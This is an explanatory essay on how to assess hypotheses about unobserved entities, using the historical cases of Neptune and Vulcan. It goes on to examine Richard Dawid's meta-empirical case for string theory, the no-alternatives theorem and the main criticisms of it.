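# Judging Hypotheses About Things No One Has Observed

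## What it means to test a claim about something unobserved

Scientists often propose unobserved entities, things that no one has detected because they are too small, too far away, beyond the reach of any signal, hidden, or not yet in existence. Examples include atoms in 1860 and strings, other universes and alien civilisations today. Some of the evidence for such things is ordinary evidence, which people get by looking for what the hypothesis predicts they will see. Some is meta-empirical, meaning an observation about the research process itself, such as the fact that physicists have searched for a rival theory for decades and found none. Philosophers and physicists disagree about how much weight meta-empirical evidence deserves. Their disagreement is easier to follow after a case in which ordinary evidence showed that one proposed entity existed and another did not.

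### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s Uranus, then the outermost known planet, was straying from the path predicted by Newton's laws. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling it off course, and calculated from the discrepancies where that planet would have to be. He sent the position to Johann Gottfried Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position in September 1846, on the night the letter reached him.

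Le Verrier had also been working on Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifts forward with each orbit. The shift is faster than Newtonian theory predicts by 43 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859 he proposed the same sort of cause, either a planet about the size of Mercury orbiting closer to the Sun or, since astronomers would probably have noticed so large a body, a belt of asteroids there. That December a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, wrote to him that he had seen a small black dot cross the Sun in March. Le Verrier visited and questioned him, and in January 1860 announced a new planet, Vulcan, which he calculated to be 21 million kilometres from the Sun with a year of under 20 days.

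Other astronomers could not find it. One of them, Emmanuel Liais, said that he had been studying the Sun from Brazil with a stronger telescope at the moment of Lescarbault's sighting, and that nothing had crossed it. Amateurs sent in more reports, and Le Verrier adjusted the orbit to fit them and announced dates for the next crossing, but observers saw no crossing on those dates. During the total eclipse of 1878, two respected observers each reported objects near the Sun, but their positions did not match. Two astronomers from the Lick Observatory in California declared the observational question closed only after photographing three more eclipses, the last in 1908. In 1915, Einstein's general relativity, which treats gravity as the curvature of spacetime, accounted for the missing 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

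Nothing in the form of the reasoning separates the success from the failure. The same man applied the same theory to the same kind of leftover in the data. If anything Vulcan had the better start, because Neptune stood behind it and gave people reason to trust the method. (Arguing from the success of similar theories to the success of a new one is the meta-inductive argument, one of three meta-empirical arguments that string theory's defenders have since put forward.)

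### Kinds of unobservability

What an investigator can do about an unobserved entity depends on why no one has observed it.

| Why no one has detected it | Example | Is a test possible in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | Atoms in 1860 | Yes, through effects on larger things or with finer instruments |
| Too distant | A planet circling a faraway star | Yes, provided some signal from it has had time to arrive |
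| Beyond any signal | A region of space whose light can never reach Earth | Not directly; only tests of the wider theory that implies it |
| Hidden | A planet lost in the Sun's glare | Yes, unless the hypothesis lets it hide from every possible search |
| Not yet in existence | A machine that no one has built | Only of the assumptions behind the forecast, until someone builds it |

Smallness and distance are practical obstacles that researchers often overcome. Hiding is harder to classify because some hidden things can still be found and others can't. The Sun's glare would hide a planet close to it, but astronomers can look for the planet during an eclipse, which removes the glare for a few minutes, or look for a dot crossing the Sun. A being that deliberately and skillfully concealed itself would escape even the best search. A hypothesis can also go from testable to untestable while keeping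 its name, when its defenders respond to each failed search by claiming that the thing is smaller or dimmer than they had said.

Bas van Fraassen raised a more general doubt about belief in anything no one could see. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he held that to accept a theory, a scientist need believe only what it implies about observable things. The scientist can calculate with electrons and plan experiments around them while remaining agnostic about whether they exist. Van Fraassen counts a thing as observable if there are circumstances in which we would observe it were it present to us. Neptune is observable because a traveller near enough would see it unaided, but electrons are not. The view appeals partly because it is cautious. Two theories that agree about everything observable will fit the same data however much anyone collects, which philosophers call underdetermination. Believing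 in one theory's unobservable parts therefore adds a risk of error, and no observation could favour that theory over the other. Critics usually object that van Fraassen draws the line between observable and unobservable in a strange place. Bacteria under a microscope and positrons leaving tracks in a cloud chamber are both hard to classify.

Ian Hacking based his answer on laboratory practice. Physicists spray electrons onto other things to change those things. Hacking thought that once people can use an entity as a tool to investigate something else, they have as good a reason to believe in it as they are ever likely to get, and that this reason survives changes in the theory of what the entity is. He also argued that when microscopes that rely on quite different physical processes show the same structure in a cell, it would be an absurd coincidence if the structure were an artefact of all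 of them.

Hacking's reply works well for small things but doesn't help with remote ones such as Neptune, which no one has ever manipulated. Van Fraassen's scruple also helps less than it might seem to, because many of the disputed entities are observable by his standard. Anyone standing near an alien engineer could see it as easily as a human one. Doubts about alien engineers therefore have to rest on the evidence, and the long argument over electrons does not apply to them.

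### Falsifiability and the demarcation problem

Critics often say that hypotheses of this kind are not science, and most have in mind a test proposed by the philosopher Karl Popper. As a young man in 1919, Popper was struck by the risk Einstein had taken in predicting how far the Sun's gravity would bend starlight, since photographs of an eclipse that year could have shown the prediction to be wrong. By contrast, when Popper once described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, Adler immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, without having seen the child. Popper concluded that a theory is scientific if it is falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some possible observation. Separating science from everything else became known as the demarcation problem.

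Falsifiability in this sense is a matter of logic. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008) explains, Popper's late writings require only that a statement contradict some describable observation, even if nobody could make that observation in practice. A theory that could be tested only with an impossibly large particle accelerator is falsifiable by this standard. Critics who call such a theory unfalsifiable usually mean that no one will be able to test it soon.

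The first difficulty is that no finite number of observations can refute a bare existence claim. A single disobedient planet would refute "All planets obey Newton's laws", but any finite list of obedient planets is compatible with "There is a planet somewhere that disobeys them". Larry Laudan (1983) pointed out in *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* that Popper's criterion therefore leaves the scientific status of well-supported claims in doubt, including the claim that there are atoms. In practice, the remedy is to make the claim more specific. The hypothesis that a planet called Vulcan orbited inside Mercury was easy to refute when it stated a mass, distance and period. The vaguer claim that something orbits there has never been refuted, and astronomers still allow that there may be asteroids up to about six kilometres across. Such asteroids could not account for Mercury's motion, which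 was the only reason anyone had for believing in Vulcan.

The other problem is that a theory alone yields no prediction. To predict Uranus's position, an astronomer needs Newton's laws, a list of the bodies pulling on it, their masses, and some assumptions about telescopes. If the prediction fails, logic shows only that at least one of these is wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in general. Massimo Pigliucci, in *The Demarcation Problem*, uses the example of Uranus, where astronomers kept Newton's laws, added a planet to the list, and were right. They were wrong when they did the same for Mercury. Popper's partial answer was a rule that scientists must accept falsification when it occurs, but the rule does not specify when that has happened.

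Imre Lakatos, who built on Popper's work, judged research programmes rather than single theories. A research programme is a sequence of theories in which each replaces the last. It is progressive if its new versions make surprising predictions that turn out to be true, and degenerating if people produce them only to fit what they already know. By this standard, the hypothesis of Neptune proved progressive within a single night in 1846, while the hypothesis of Vulcan, whose orbit was adjusted after each reported sighting, degenerated over decades. This verdict seems right, but it depends on later events, and nobody could have reached it in January 1860 by examining the Vulcan hypothesis alone.

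Laudan wanted to drop the question of what makes a claim scientific. He argued that a useful criterion must give conditions both necessary and sufficient for being scientific, because otherwise it couldn't both identify some claims as science and rule others out. No proposal had done this. Popper's criterion let in flat-Earthers and astrologers if they named an observation that would change their minds. Requiring claims to be well tested fails too, because new conjectures in physics are untested, while much of carpentry is thoroughly tested. Laudan thought that what people call science is too varied for any one set of conditions to fit. Testability also has no bearing on whether to believe a theory, because a highly testable theory may have failed every test.

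Most specialists now agree that Popper's criterion does not work, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*. Fewer accept that the distinction between science and pseudoscience is empty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the distinction by comparing a palaeontologist who has misidentified a dinosaur's thigh bone with a creationist who believes that people lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus*. Both are mistaken, but the palaeontologist will listen to colleagues, while the creationist has a set of tactics for avoiding their criticism. Many authors therefore use lists of warning signs, such as handpicked examples or an unwillingness to test. These lists have grown unwieldy, and the Stanford encyclopedia mentions a compilation of 70 criteria from 21 of them.

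Pigliucci prefers to treat science as Ludwig Wittgenstein treated games, as a family of activities that resemble each other in overlapping ways but share no single feature. He places fields on a plane with two axes, empirical support and theoretical soundness. Particle physics scores high on both and astrology low on both. String theory has sophisticated mathematics but no connection to new data, and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence has, by his account, no data and only a sketchy theory. The two scores describe a field better than a yes-or-no verdict on whether it is science. This view is also closer to Laudan's than Pigliucci allows, because someone who knows how well supported and coherent a field is learns little more from hearing it called "quasi-science".

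### Bayes' theorem

Degrees of support need a measure, and the usual one is probability. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ once some evidence $E$ is in:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not-}H)\,P(\text{not-}H)}$$

$P(H)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and $P(H \mid E)$ is the posterior, its probability after the evidence. $P(E \mid H)$ is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and $P(E \mid \text{not-}H)$ is how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false. Evidence confirms a hypothesis if it raises the hypothesis's probability even slightly, so confirmation in this sense is far from proof.

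Suppose, with invented numbers, that an astronomer in the 1870s gives Vulcan's existence a prior probability of 60 percent. An eclipse search would miss a real Vulcan one time in five. If Vulcan doesn't exist, the search is certain to find nothing, assuming no false sightings, though these were a real possibility in 1878. If the search finds nothing, the posterior probability is 0.2 × 0.6 divided by (0.2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4), or 0.12/0.52, which is about 23 percent. A second failed search of the same quality, with independent chances of error, lowers it to about 6 percent, and a third to about 1 percent.

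An existence claim that no observation could strictly refute can still become very improbable. How fast its probability falls depends on how likely each search was to succeed. If Vulcan's defenders make the planet so small that every search would miss it, the probability of an empty result if Vulcan exists rises from 0.2 to 1. An empty result is then equally likely whether or not Vulcan exists, so it has no bearing on the hypothesis, and the probability that Vulcan exists stays at 60 percent however many searches fail.

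### Unconceived alternatives

Much of the 60 percent came from Mercury's 43 arcseconds, which a planet would produce and for which no one had another good explanation. In the theorem, the lack of another good explanation means a low value for $P(E \mid \text{not-}H)$. But "not-$H$" stands for every other possibility, including the ones nobody has thought of, so no one can calculate with it as they could with a single rival theory. Philosophers call it the catchall. In 1859 it included general relativity, which predicts the 43 arcseconds without a planet. An astronomer who had known of general relativity would therefore have drawn almost no support for Vulcan from Mercury's orbit.

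The philosopher Kyle Stanford generalised from cases like this. An unconceived alternative is an explanation that fits the data but that no one has thought of yet. Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly settled on the best theory they had while missing a serious competitor that the evidence of the time supported equally well. He inferred that the same is probably true now. *Science & Speculation* (Adrian Currie, 2021) reports that Stanford also thinks modern science is badly placed to find such alternatives, because professional training and peer review keep researchers inside the prevailing theory.

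One can resist the inference from past to present, perhaps because today's scientists search more thoroughly or have less left to miss. Darrell Rowbottom's *Extending the Argument from Unconceived Alternatives* offers a version of the argument that does not need this inference. To say that a theory is probable, someone has to put a figure on the catchall. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought this hopeless, since "we would have to predict the future course of the history of science". He proposed comparing a theory only with its known rivals. This is sensible, but beating those rivals shows only that a theory is the best so far. Rowbottom asks what entitles anyone to go from there to "probably true", and leaves the burden of justifying that step with those who take it. He adds that even the comparison can mislead, because people may not yet have worked out what a theory implies. For example,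 mathematicians could not solve the equations for the tides for well over a century, until computers arrived.

Any argument by elimination can fail because of an explanation no one has thought of. "It is A, B or C; it is not B or C; so it is A" is valid logic, but its first premise may be false if the list leaves a possibility out, and scientists can seldom be sure that a list of explanations is complete. The risk is much smaller once the proposed object has been detected. When Galle saw a planet through his telescope, close to where Le Verrier had predicted it, there was little room for another explanation because almost nothing else would have looked like that. Hypotheses supported only by their explanatory success lack this kind of evidence, so their defenders need some other reason to think that the list of rivals is nearly complete. The no-alternatives argument in string theory is an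 attempt to provide such a reason, based on the failure to find other theories.

### Scientific, probable, worth pursuing

Laudan complained that the demarcation debate had merged the question of what makes a belief scientific with the question of what makes it well founded or fertile. Being well founded also differs from being fertile, so we can ask separately whether a hypothesis is scientific, whether it is probable, and whether it is worth pursuing. The answers often differ. The claim that the Earth is flat is testable and so, on Popper's criterion, scientific, but it is certainly false and not worth pursuing. In 1860, the hypothesis that the planet Vulcan existed was testable, fairly probable and well worth a search. By 1909 it was just as testable but very improbable, and another eclipse expedition to look for the planet would have been hard to justify. The charge that claims about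 superintelligence are unfalsifiable concerns only whether they are scientific, so someone who accepts it still has to decide how probable the claims are and whether to work on them.

Pursuit has had the least attention from philosophers. Peter Achinstein tried to correct this in his book *Speculation*. He defines speculating as introducing an assumption, while explaining or predicting something, without knowing that there is evidence for the assumption. Samuel Schindler's review of the book, also titled *Speculation*, describes three views Achinstein rejects: Newton's official view that scientists should not speculate at all, the view of Popper and others that they may speculate if they then test the result, and Paul Feyerabend's view that they may speculate without limit. Achinstein takes the pragmatic view that whether a speculation is good depends on the aims and situation of the person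 making it and of the person judging it.

That is hard to disagree with but also hard to apply. Schindler complains that Achinstein never says what the pragmatic standards are. He also objects that the definition depends too much on who is speaking, since it counts a person who has never learned of the evidence for climate change as speculating about it. In another review, *Speculation*, Chris Haufe (2019) objects that the category is too broad. Achinstein includes assumptions that nobody offers as true, such as the imaginary fluid that James Clerk Maxwell used to picture electric and magnetic fields. Haufe replies that asking for evidence of Maxwell's fluid is like asking for evidence that Hamlet was of noble birth.

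Currie does better by calling a hypothesis speculative when people put it forward for what it can produce, whatever the evidence for it. It may open a new line of research, help develop an experiment or theory that later no longer depends on it, or show that something is possible. It may also connect two bodies of knowledge. For example, a palaeontologist who suggests that an animal died out because grassland replaced its forest connects what is known about the animal with what is known about the spread of grasses. Evidence matters a good deal when a speculation is used to connect bodies of knowledge, but hardly at all when it is used to show that something is possible. In earlier work, Currie and Kim Sterelny called a speculation idle when it cannot direct further inquiry, for instance toward evidence that would favour one scenario over another.

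According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Rothbart proposed a stricter rule: before anyone spends effort testing a theory, the theory should match its rival's explanatory successes and have testable implications that conflict with the rival's. This is a reasonable rule for allotting telescope time but would be a poor one for deciding what to think about, since the implications of a new idea have seldom been worked out.

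Currie's account also shows that the familiar complaint about "mere speculation" is fair when someone asks others to believe a hypothesis just because it is promising. It is at least as easy to make the opposite mistake and dismiss a line of work because its central claim is probably false. Vulcan did not exist, but the half-century search for it was useful. By 1915 the search had ruled out the obvious explanation for Mercury's orbit, leaving the 43 arcseconds for Einstein to explain.

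## String theory: confidence without a test

According to string theory, the smallest constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings. Each way of vibrating would look from a distance like a different kind of particle, and one of them has the properties of the graviton, the particle that would carry gravity. Physicists therefore hope that the theory will unite quantum mechanics with general relativity, and gravity with the other forces of nature. They cannot test it directly, because in the usual versions of the theory a string is so short that its structure would show up only in collisions about a million billion times as energetic as those at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. The theory is also unfinished, and no one has derived specific predictions from it that experiments at lower energies might check.

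Many string theorists trust the theory despite the lack of a test. Joseph Polchinski, a prominent string theorist, put the probability that it is correct at 98.5 percent, a figure quoted in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (Rovelli, 2016). Richard Dawid, a philosopher at Stockholm University and former string theorist, thinks that a good deal of this confidence can be reasonable, though not certainty. His book *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) identified three meta-empirical arguments behind it.

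### Three arguments about the search for theories

*The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (Dawid, 2017) summarises all three arguments. The premise of the no-alternatives argument is that scientists have searched long and hard for another theory that solves the same problem and have not found one. The premise of the meta-inductive argument is that earlier theories in the field that resembled the new one in some relevant way have tended to pass their tests. The main example is the Standard Model of particle physics, which covers the known particles and every force except gravity. The unexpected-explanation argument applies when a theory developed for one purpose turns out to explain other things as well. String theorists point to the entropy of black holes, a measure of how many internal arrangements a black hole could have. For certain idealised black holes,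 they counted the arrangements and got the value that physicists had already derived by other reasoning. This is agreement between two calculations, since no one has measured the entropy of a black hole.

In each case Dawid concludes that the theory is more likely to be viable, meaning that it agrees with all the data anyone could collect within a stated range of tests, such as all collisions up to a certain energy. He speaks of viability rather than truth because physicists know that some of their most successful theories are not strictly true. The Standard Model, for example, leaves out gravity, so it is at best an approximation to a more fundamental theory.

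All three arguments support this conclusion by suggesting that few rival theories are possible. The fewer there are, the less likely it is that scientists have settled on the wrong theory. If there are no rivals, scientists who look for one will fail. If problems in a field usually have only one or two possible solutions, the theories people propose there will often turn out to be right. The connection is less obvious for unexpected explanations. Suppose a field has ten unsolved problems. If a thousand theories are possible, there is no reason to expect a theory built to solve one problem to solve any of the others. But if only one theory is possible, and the problems have solutions, that theory must solve all ten.

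This is an attempt to assess the catchall, the explanations that no one has thought of. Data that fit the known theory can't show how many there are, because the data would fit an unconceived alternative just as well. Dawid therefore looks for evidence of their number in the history of the search.

He accepts meta-empirical evidence for a theory only under three conditions. The evidence must be an observation about the world beyond "the system made up of scientists and their theories". An intermediate hypothesis, here that few rivals are possible, must lead us to expect the evidence and make the theory more likely to be viable. The theory must also have testable consequences, at least once people understand it fully. Otherwise it would be trivially viable, since no data could disagree with it.

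Elegance is not the required observation about the world, because it is a feature of the theory itself and people have no agreed way to measure it. The philosopher Dean Rickles had suggested that producing new mathematics counts in a theory's favour. Dawid replies that no one has found a suitable intermediate hypothesis. Nineteenth-century mathematicians got much new mathematics from spaces with a great many dimensions precisely because their work was no longer tied to physical reality.

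It is less clear that the no-alternatives argument meets the requirement about the external world, since "physicists have found no rival" looks like an observation about physicists. The best defence is that the result of a search can depend on what is there to find. That astronomers found no planet in their eclipse photographs was also a fact about their efforts, but it was good evidence against Vulcan. Whether theorists' failure to find a rival is similarly informative depends on how likely they were to find one if one existed.

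Dawid admits that none of the arguments is strong alone. A failed search for alternatives may just mean that scientists weren't clever or diligent enough. The record of earlier theories is irrelevant if the new theory is unlike them. Unexpected explanations may come from a deeper connection between the problems, which a quite different theory could also use. He hopes the arguments can make up for each other's weaknesses. A run of successful predictions is hard to explain if scientists lack ability, so a good record makes it more plausible that a search failed because there are few rivals. The relevant record, given the no-alternatives argument, is that of earlier theories that also had no known rivals. He thinks the case for string theory also requires unexpected explanations, because the theory is so much harder than its predecessors that one might doubt whether physicists understand the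 subject well enough to judge what else is possible.

### The no-alternatives theorem

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, proved that a failed search can raise a theory's probability. Their proof uses four variables:

- $T$ is the proposition that the known theory is viable. (They call it "empirically adequate", meaning consistent with past and future observations.)
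- $Y$ is the number of rivals. $Y_k$ is the proposition that there are exactly $k$ of them, and $y_k$ is its probability.
- $D$ is the difficulty of finding a rival, which covers the hardness of the problem, the ability of the scientists, and their mathematical and experimental resources. $D_j$ is the proposition that the difficulty has level $j$, and $d_j$ is its probability.
- $F$ is the proposition that scientists have searched and have not found a rival.

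A rival theory must satisfy certain theoretical constraints, fit the existing data, and make predictions that some future experiment could distinguish from those of the known theory. Dawid and colleagues leave most of the details to scientists but add two rules for counting rivals. Theories that make exactly the same predictions count as one, and so do theories that differ only in a detail such as the value of a parameter. Without these rules, anyone could produce endless rivals by slightly changing a parameter.

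Let $t_k = P(T \mid Y_k)$ be the probability that the theory is viable if there are $k$ rivals, and let $f_{kj} = P(F \mid Y_k, D_j)$ be the probability that the search fails if there are $k$ rivals and the difficulty is $j$. The assumptions are as follows.

- **A1:** $T \perp F \mid Y$. For someone who already knew how many rivals there were, the failure of the search would have no further bearing on whether the theory is viable.
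- **A2:** $D \perp Y$. The difficulty of the search is independent of the number of rivals.
- **A3:** $f_{kj}$ never increases with $k$ and never decreases with $j$. Extra rivals don't make failure more likely, and extra difficulty doesn't make it less likely.
- **A4:** $t_k$ never increases with $k$. Extra rivals don't make the known theory more likely to be viable.
- **A5:** For at least one pair of numbers $i < k$, both of which have some probability of being the number of rivals, $t_i > t_k$, and $f_{ij} > f_{kj}$ at some level of difficulty $j$. (That level needs a probability above zero, which the paper leaves implicit.)

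Given these assumptions, $P(T \mid F) > P(T)$, so the failed search confirms the theory. To prove it, one has to show that $P(T,F) - P(T)P(F)$ is positive. The assumptions about independence allow each term to be written out:

$$P(F)=\sum_{i,j} d_j y_i f_{ij}, \qquad P(T)=\sum_k y_k t_k, \qquad P(T,F)=\sum_{i,j} d_j y_i t_i f_{ij}$$

Now multiply $P(T,F)$ by $\sum_k y_k$, which equals 1 and so changes nothing, and subtract the product of the other two. Every pair of numbers $i$ and $k$ then appears twice, once in each order. Grouping the two appearances gives

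$$P(T,F)-P(T)P(F)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j}\sum_{i}\sum_{k\neq i} d_j\,y_i\,y_k\,(t_i-t_k)(f_{ij}-f_{kj})$$

If $i < k$, then $t_i - t_k$ is zero or positive by A4, and $f_{ij} - f_{kj}$ is zero or positive by A3. If $i > k$, both differences are zero or negative. Their product is zero or positive in both cases, so no term is negative, and by A5 at least one is positive. In other words, viable theories and failed searches are both more common when there are few rivals, so they tend to occur together.

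Dawid and colleagues extended the theorem to cover the possibility that there are infinitely many rivals. It still holds for anyone who gives that possibility a probability below 1, so only someone who is certain that there are infinitely many rivals can ignore a failed search altogether.

### How much a failed search is worth

A rise in probability may be tiny, so a numerical example is useful. Suppose a theory has no rivals with probability 0.25 and four rivals with probability 0.75. It is certain to be viable if it has no rivals and has a one-in-five chance if it has four. The probability that it is viable is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.40.

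Scientists now search for rivals, and each rival, if it exists, has a 30 percent chance of being found, independently of the others. If there are four rivals, the probability of missing them all is 0.7⁴, or about 0.24. If there are none, the search is certain to find nothing. So if scientists find nothing, the probability that there are no rivals rises from 0.25 to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.24), or about 0.58. The probability that the theory is viable rises from 0.40 to 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.2, or about 0.67.

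But the calculation assumed that the scientists had a decent chance of finding a rival. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the problem is so hard that they would have only a 2 percent chance of finding each rival. On a hard problem, they would miss all four rivals about 92 percent of the time. The average over the two levels of difficulty is about 58 percent, so failure is no longer surprising even if rivals exist.

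| Probability that | Before the search | After it fails, with a 30% chance of finding each rival | After it fails, if the problem may be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| no rivals exist | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| the theory is viable | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| the problem is hard | 0.50 (last column only) | – | 0.69 |

The failed search now supports the hypothesis that the problem is hard more than it supports the theory. Dawid and colleagues show that the ratio $P(D_j \mid F)/P(D_j)$ never falls as the difficulty $j$ increases, and they concede that failure may confirm "this is too complicated for our current science" more strongly than it confirms the theory. They found no general rule for when this happens, because it depends on prior probabilities, about which scientists may reasonably differ.

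The model may also be wrong to assume that a problem's difficulty affects a theory's viability only through the search for alternatives. If a problem is so hard that physicists can't find the other solutions, they may also have made mistakes in the one they found. The failed search would then count partly against the known theory, and A1 would be false.

Dawid and colleagues suggest that scientists could use the meta-inductive argument to set the starting probabilities. If similar theories in the field have passed their tests, scientists can estimate how few rivals those theories had and use that estimate for the new one. Suppose they conclude from this record that the probability of no rivals is 0.6 instead of 0.25. Still allowing for the chance that the problem is hard, the failed search then raises the theory's probability from 0.68 to about 0.78. Most of that probability was there before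 the search began, and it came from the record.

Tushar Menon (2018), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, accepts that a failed search can confirm a theory but argues that the theorem can't guarantee more than a negligible amount of confirmation. Dawid's programme needs more than that. The example supports Menon. In the easier search, each rival has a 30 percent chance of being found. If the starting probability that there are no rivals is only 0.01, the failed search raises the theory's probability from 0.21 to 0.23. If that starting probability is the original 0.25, but the alternative to no rivals is exactly one rival, with an even chance that the known theory is the viable one, the rise is from 0.625 to 0.66. Menon thought that a large effect requires someone to rig the starting probabilities.

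Dawid (2021) replied in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the probabilities needed are plausible "in a successful research field". That seems right, since a 25 percent chance of no rivals is not contrived where theorists have often been right before. But the theorem then shows only that a failed search for rivals should raise our confidence in a theory. How much it should do so for string theory depends on whether string theory belongs to a successful field in the relevant sense.

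Chall's *Doubts for Dawid's non-empirical theory assessment* (2018) challenges the appeal to that record. Chall argues that the meta-inductive argument adds nothing, because new theories grow out of old ones and scientists already credit them with their predecessors' successful predictions in the ordinary course of developing and testing them. Chall also argues that since Dawid's arguments depend on each other, the failure of one casts doubt on the whole account.

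The point about double counting is fair. If string theory gets credit for containing general relativity, then general relativity's success can't count again as the success of a similar theory. Any rival to string theory would also have to reproduce general relativity's successful predictions, so those predictions can't favour string theory over the rival. But a record of theories that passed new tests is evidence that rivals were scarce in the first place. In *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, a reply to three criticisms, Dawid (2020) maintains that the method is coherent and discriminating enough to indicate viability. Chall's point about interdependence still holds, though. Without a relevant record, the no-alternatives argument gives only the 0.49 in the table, or worse.

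### Do fewer rivals make a theory more likely?

Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.'s [2015] No Alternatives Argument*, questions the requirement in A4 and A5 that a theory's probability depend on the number of its rivals. An empiricist thinks that only evidence within a theory's domain can bear on its probability, and the number of rivals is not usually such evidence. Assuming that this number matters therefore means assuming that meta-empirical evidence can confirm a theory, which is what the proof was meant to establish.

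Dawid and colleagues argued that scientists have no perfectly reliable way to pick the right theory from the ones that fit the data. Van Basshuysen answers that scientists have reasons for the theory they hold and don't choose it at random. The worked example spread the probability evenly over all the candidates, which gave a theory with four rivals a one-in-five chance. But it is odd to treat a theory one has worked on for years as no more probable than four that nobody has imagined.

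Van Basshuysen also offers a counterexample in which ten theories each have a probability of 0.1. Five of them imply some background hypothesis, and the other five imply that it is false. Then one of the first five drops out. This makes the background hypothesis less probable, and he argues that the four remaining theories that imply it should become less probable too. He calculates that each of the four falls from 0.1 to about 0.099, while each of the other five rises to about 0.123. So some theories would become less probable even though they have fewer rivals.

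Van Basshuysen's counterexample doesn't work. Once one theory is ruled out, the ordinary rule gives each of the nine remaining theories a probability of 1/9. Four of them imply the background hypothesis, so its probability has already fallen from 1/2 to 4/9. He then treats that fall as further evidence, which counts the same evidence twice. His final probabilities add up to slightly more than 1.

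His general complaint is harder to dismiss. The best reply is in Dawid's 2017 paper, although it isn't addressed to van Basshuysen. Everyone who relies on a well-tested theory expects its next prediction to come true, but the data so far also fit countless other theories that predict something else. Unless we think few of those are serious possibilities, Dawid says, we have no reason to expect ours to be the one that keeps succeeding. An empiricist who trusts an established theory to predict the next experiment therefore already assumes something about how scarce its rivals are. This doesn't prove A4, but it makes it awkward for an empiricist to reject every link between scarcity and probability. The argument also applies to someone like van Fraassen's agnostic, since viability concerns only what people could observe.

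A4 can still fail for a reason that matters more in practice. The theorem covers only rivals that satisfy a chosen set of constraints. Tightening the constraints reduces the number of rivals, but it makes the theory more probable only if the right theory was likely to satisfy them. If the right theory has only an even chance of satisfying them, a theory without rivals has at most an even chance of being viable. Every viability figure in the first version of the example is then halved, and the failed search raises the theory's probability of being viable from 0.20 to 0.33.

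### Rivals, and the reasons for ruling them out

String theory has at least one alternative, loop quantum gravity, which treats space itself as made of discrete pieces and does not use strings. Carlo Rovelli, who works on loop quantum gravity, says its supporters also call their theory the only game in town, because under their assumptions it is. Any theory can be the only option under suitable assumptions, and those assumptions may be wrong.

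String theorists can answer that they want a single theory of all the forces, including gravity, whereas loop quantum gravity is primarily a theory of gravity. Given that aim, they may well be right that nobody has anything comparable. Wolf (2023), in *Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment*, reports that Dawid and string theorists generally think their case for having no alternatives is uniquely strong, and that opinions on string theory diverge sharply. But this answer helps their case only if the correct theory of gravity is likely to be a theory of all the other forces too, and the failure to find a rival can't show that.

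Rovelli also thinks that the method encourages self-deception. People collect arguments for what they already believe, and science has succeeded by making them check those arguments against nature. String theorists once expected to derive the parameters of the Standard Model and the three families of particles from their theory, but they have not done so. They also predicted a negative cosmological constant (the number that governs how empty space affects the expansion of the universe), deviations from Newton's law of gravity at distances under a millimetre, black holes at CERN, and new "supersymmetric" particles. All of these predictions failed, he writes. The theory is flexible enough to survive, but a Bayesian who would have raised its probability if the predictions had succeeded has to lower it when they fail. He finds Polchinski's 98.5 percent hard to reconcile with these failures.

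The argument is sound, although its force depends on how strongly string theory implied each prediction. If the theory made supersymmetric particles at accessible energies only slightly more likely, their absence should lower its probability only slightly. Rovelli says the drop should be dramatic but gives no figures. Still, Dawid's method requires including the failed predictions in the same calculation as the failed searches for rival theories.

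Part of the dispute was over the word "confirmation". Rovelli observes that in the Bayesian sense, seeing a Chinese person in Piccadilly Circus confirms that most Londoners are Chinese. Physicists use "confirmed" for theories reliable enough to stake their lives on, and some of them, including George Ellis and Joseph Silk in a 2014 protest in *Nature*, thought Dawid was lowering that standard. Dawid replied that he had never meant conclusive confirmation. He says no field of science has ever reached that without empirical evidence, and he doesn't expect physics to do so. He compares meta-empirical evidence to testimony. Enough reliable witnesses can justify a belief, but the best check is still to go and look. He does insist that the effect can be significant, meaning that it can bring a theory to a substantial probability from a wide range of starting probabilities.

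Daniele Oriti, another physicist who works on quantum gravity, agrees that scientists need some way to assess theories before test results are available, but he objects to the premise that there are no alternatives. In *No alternative to proliferation* (2017), he says that this is never true when one looks closely at a field. Scientists arrive at "no alternatives" by setting requirements that only one theory meets, or by leaving out ideas they consider underdeveloped. Either way, they have already judged the rivals by other standards, and in the no-alternatives argument they present the outcome of that judgement as new evidence. An idea may also be underdeveloped because the jobs and money went elsewhere and few people worked on it.

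Oriti recommends the reverse policy, which he calls the principle of proliferation and traces to Paul Feyerabend and John Stuart Mill. Scientists should build as many alternatives to the leading theory as they can, and develop them far enough to make a fair comparison. He would check an unexpected explanation the same way. If string theory explains something because of a more general principle, then another theory that shares the principle should explain it too, and the only way to find out is to construct one. For the meta-inductive argument, he wants a proper success rate, so historians would have to count the failures as well as the triumphs, and show that scientists had trusted the theories for the reasons in question.

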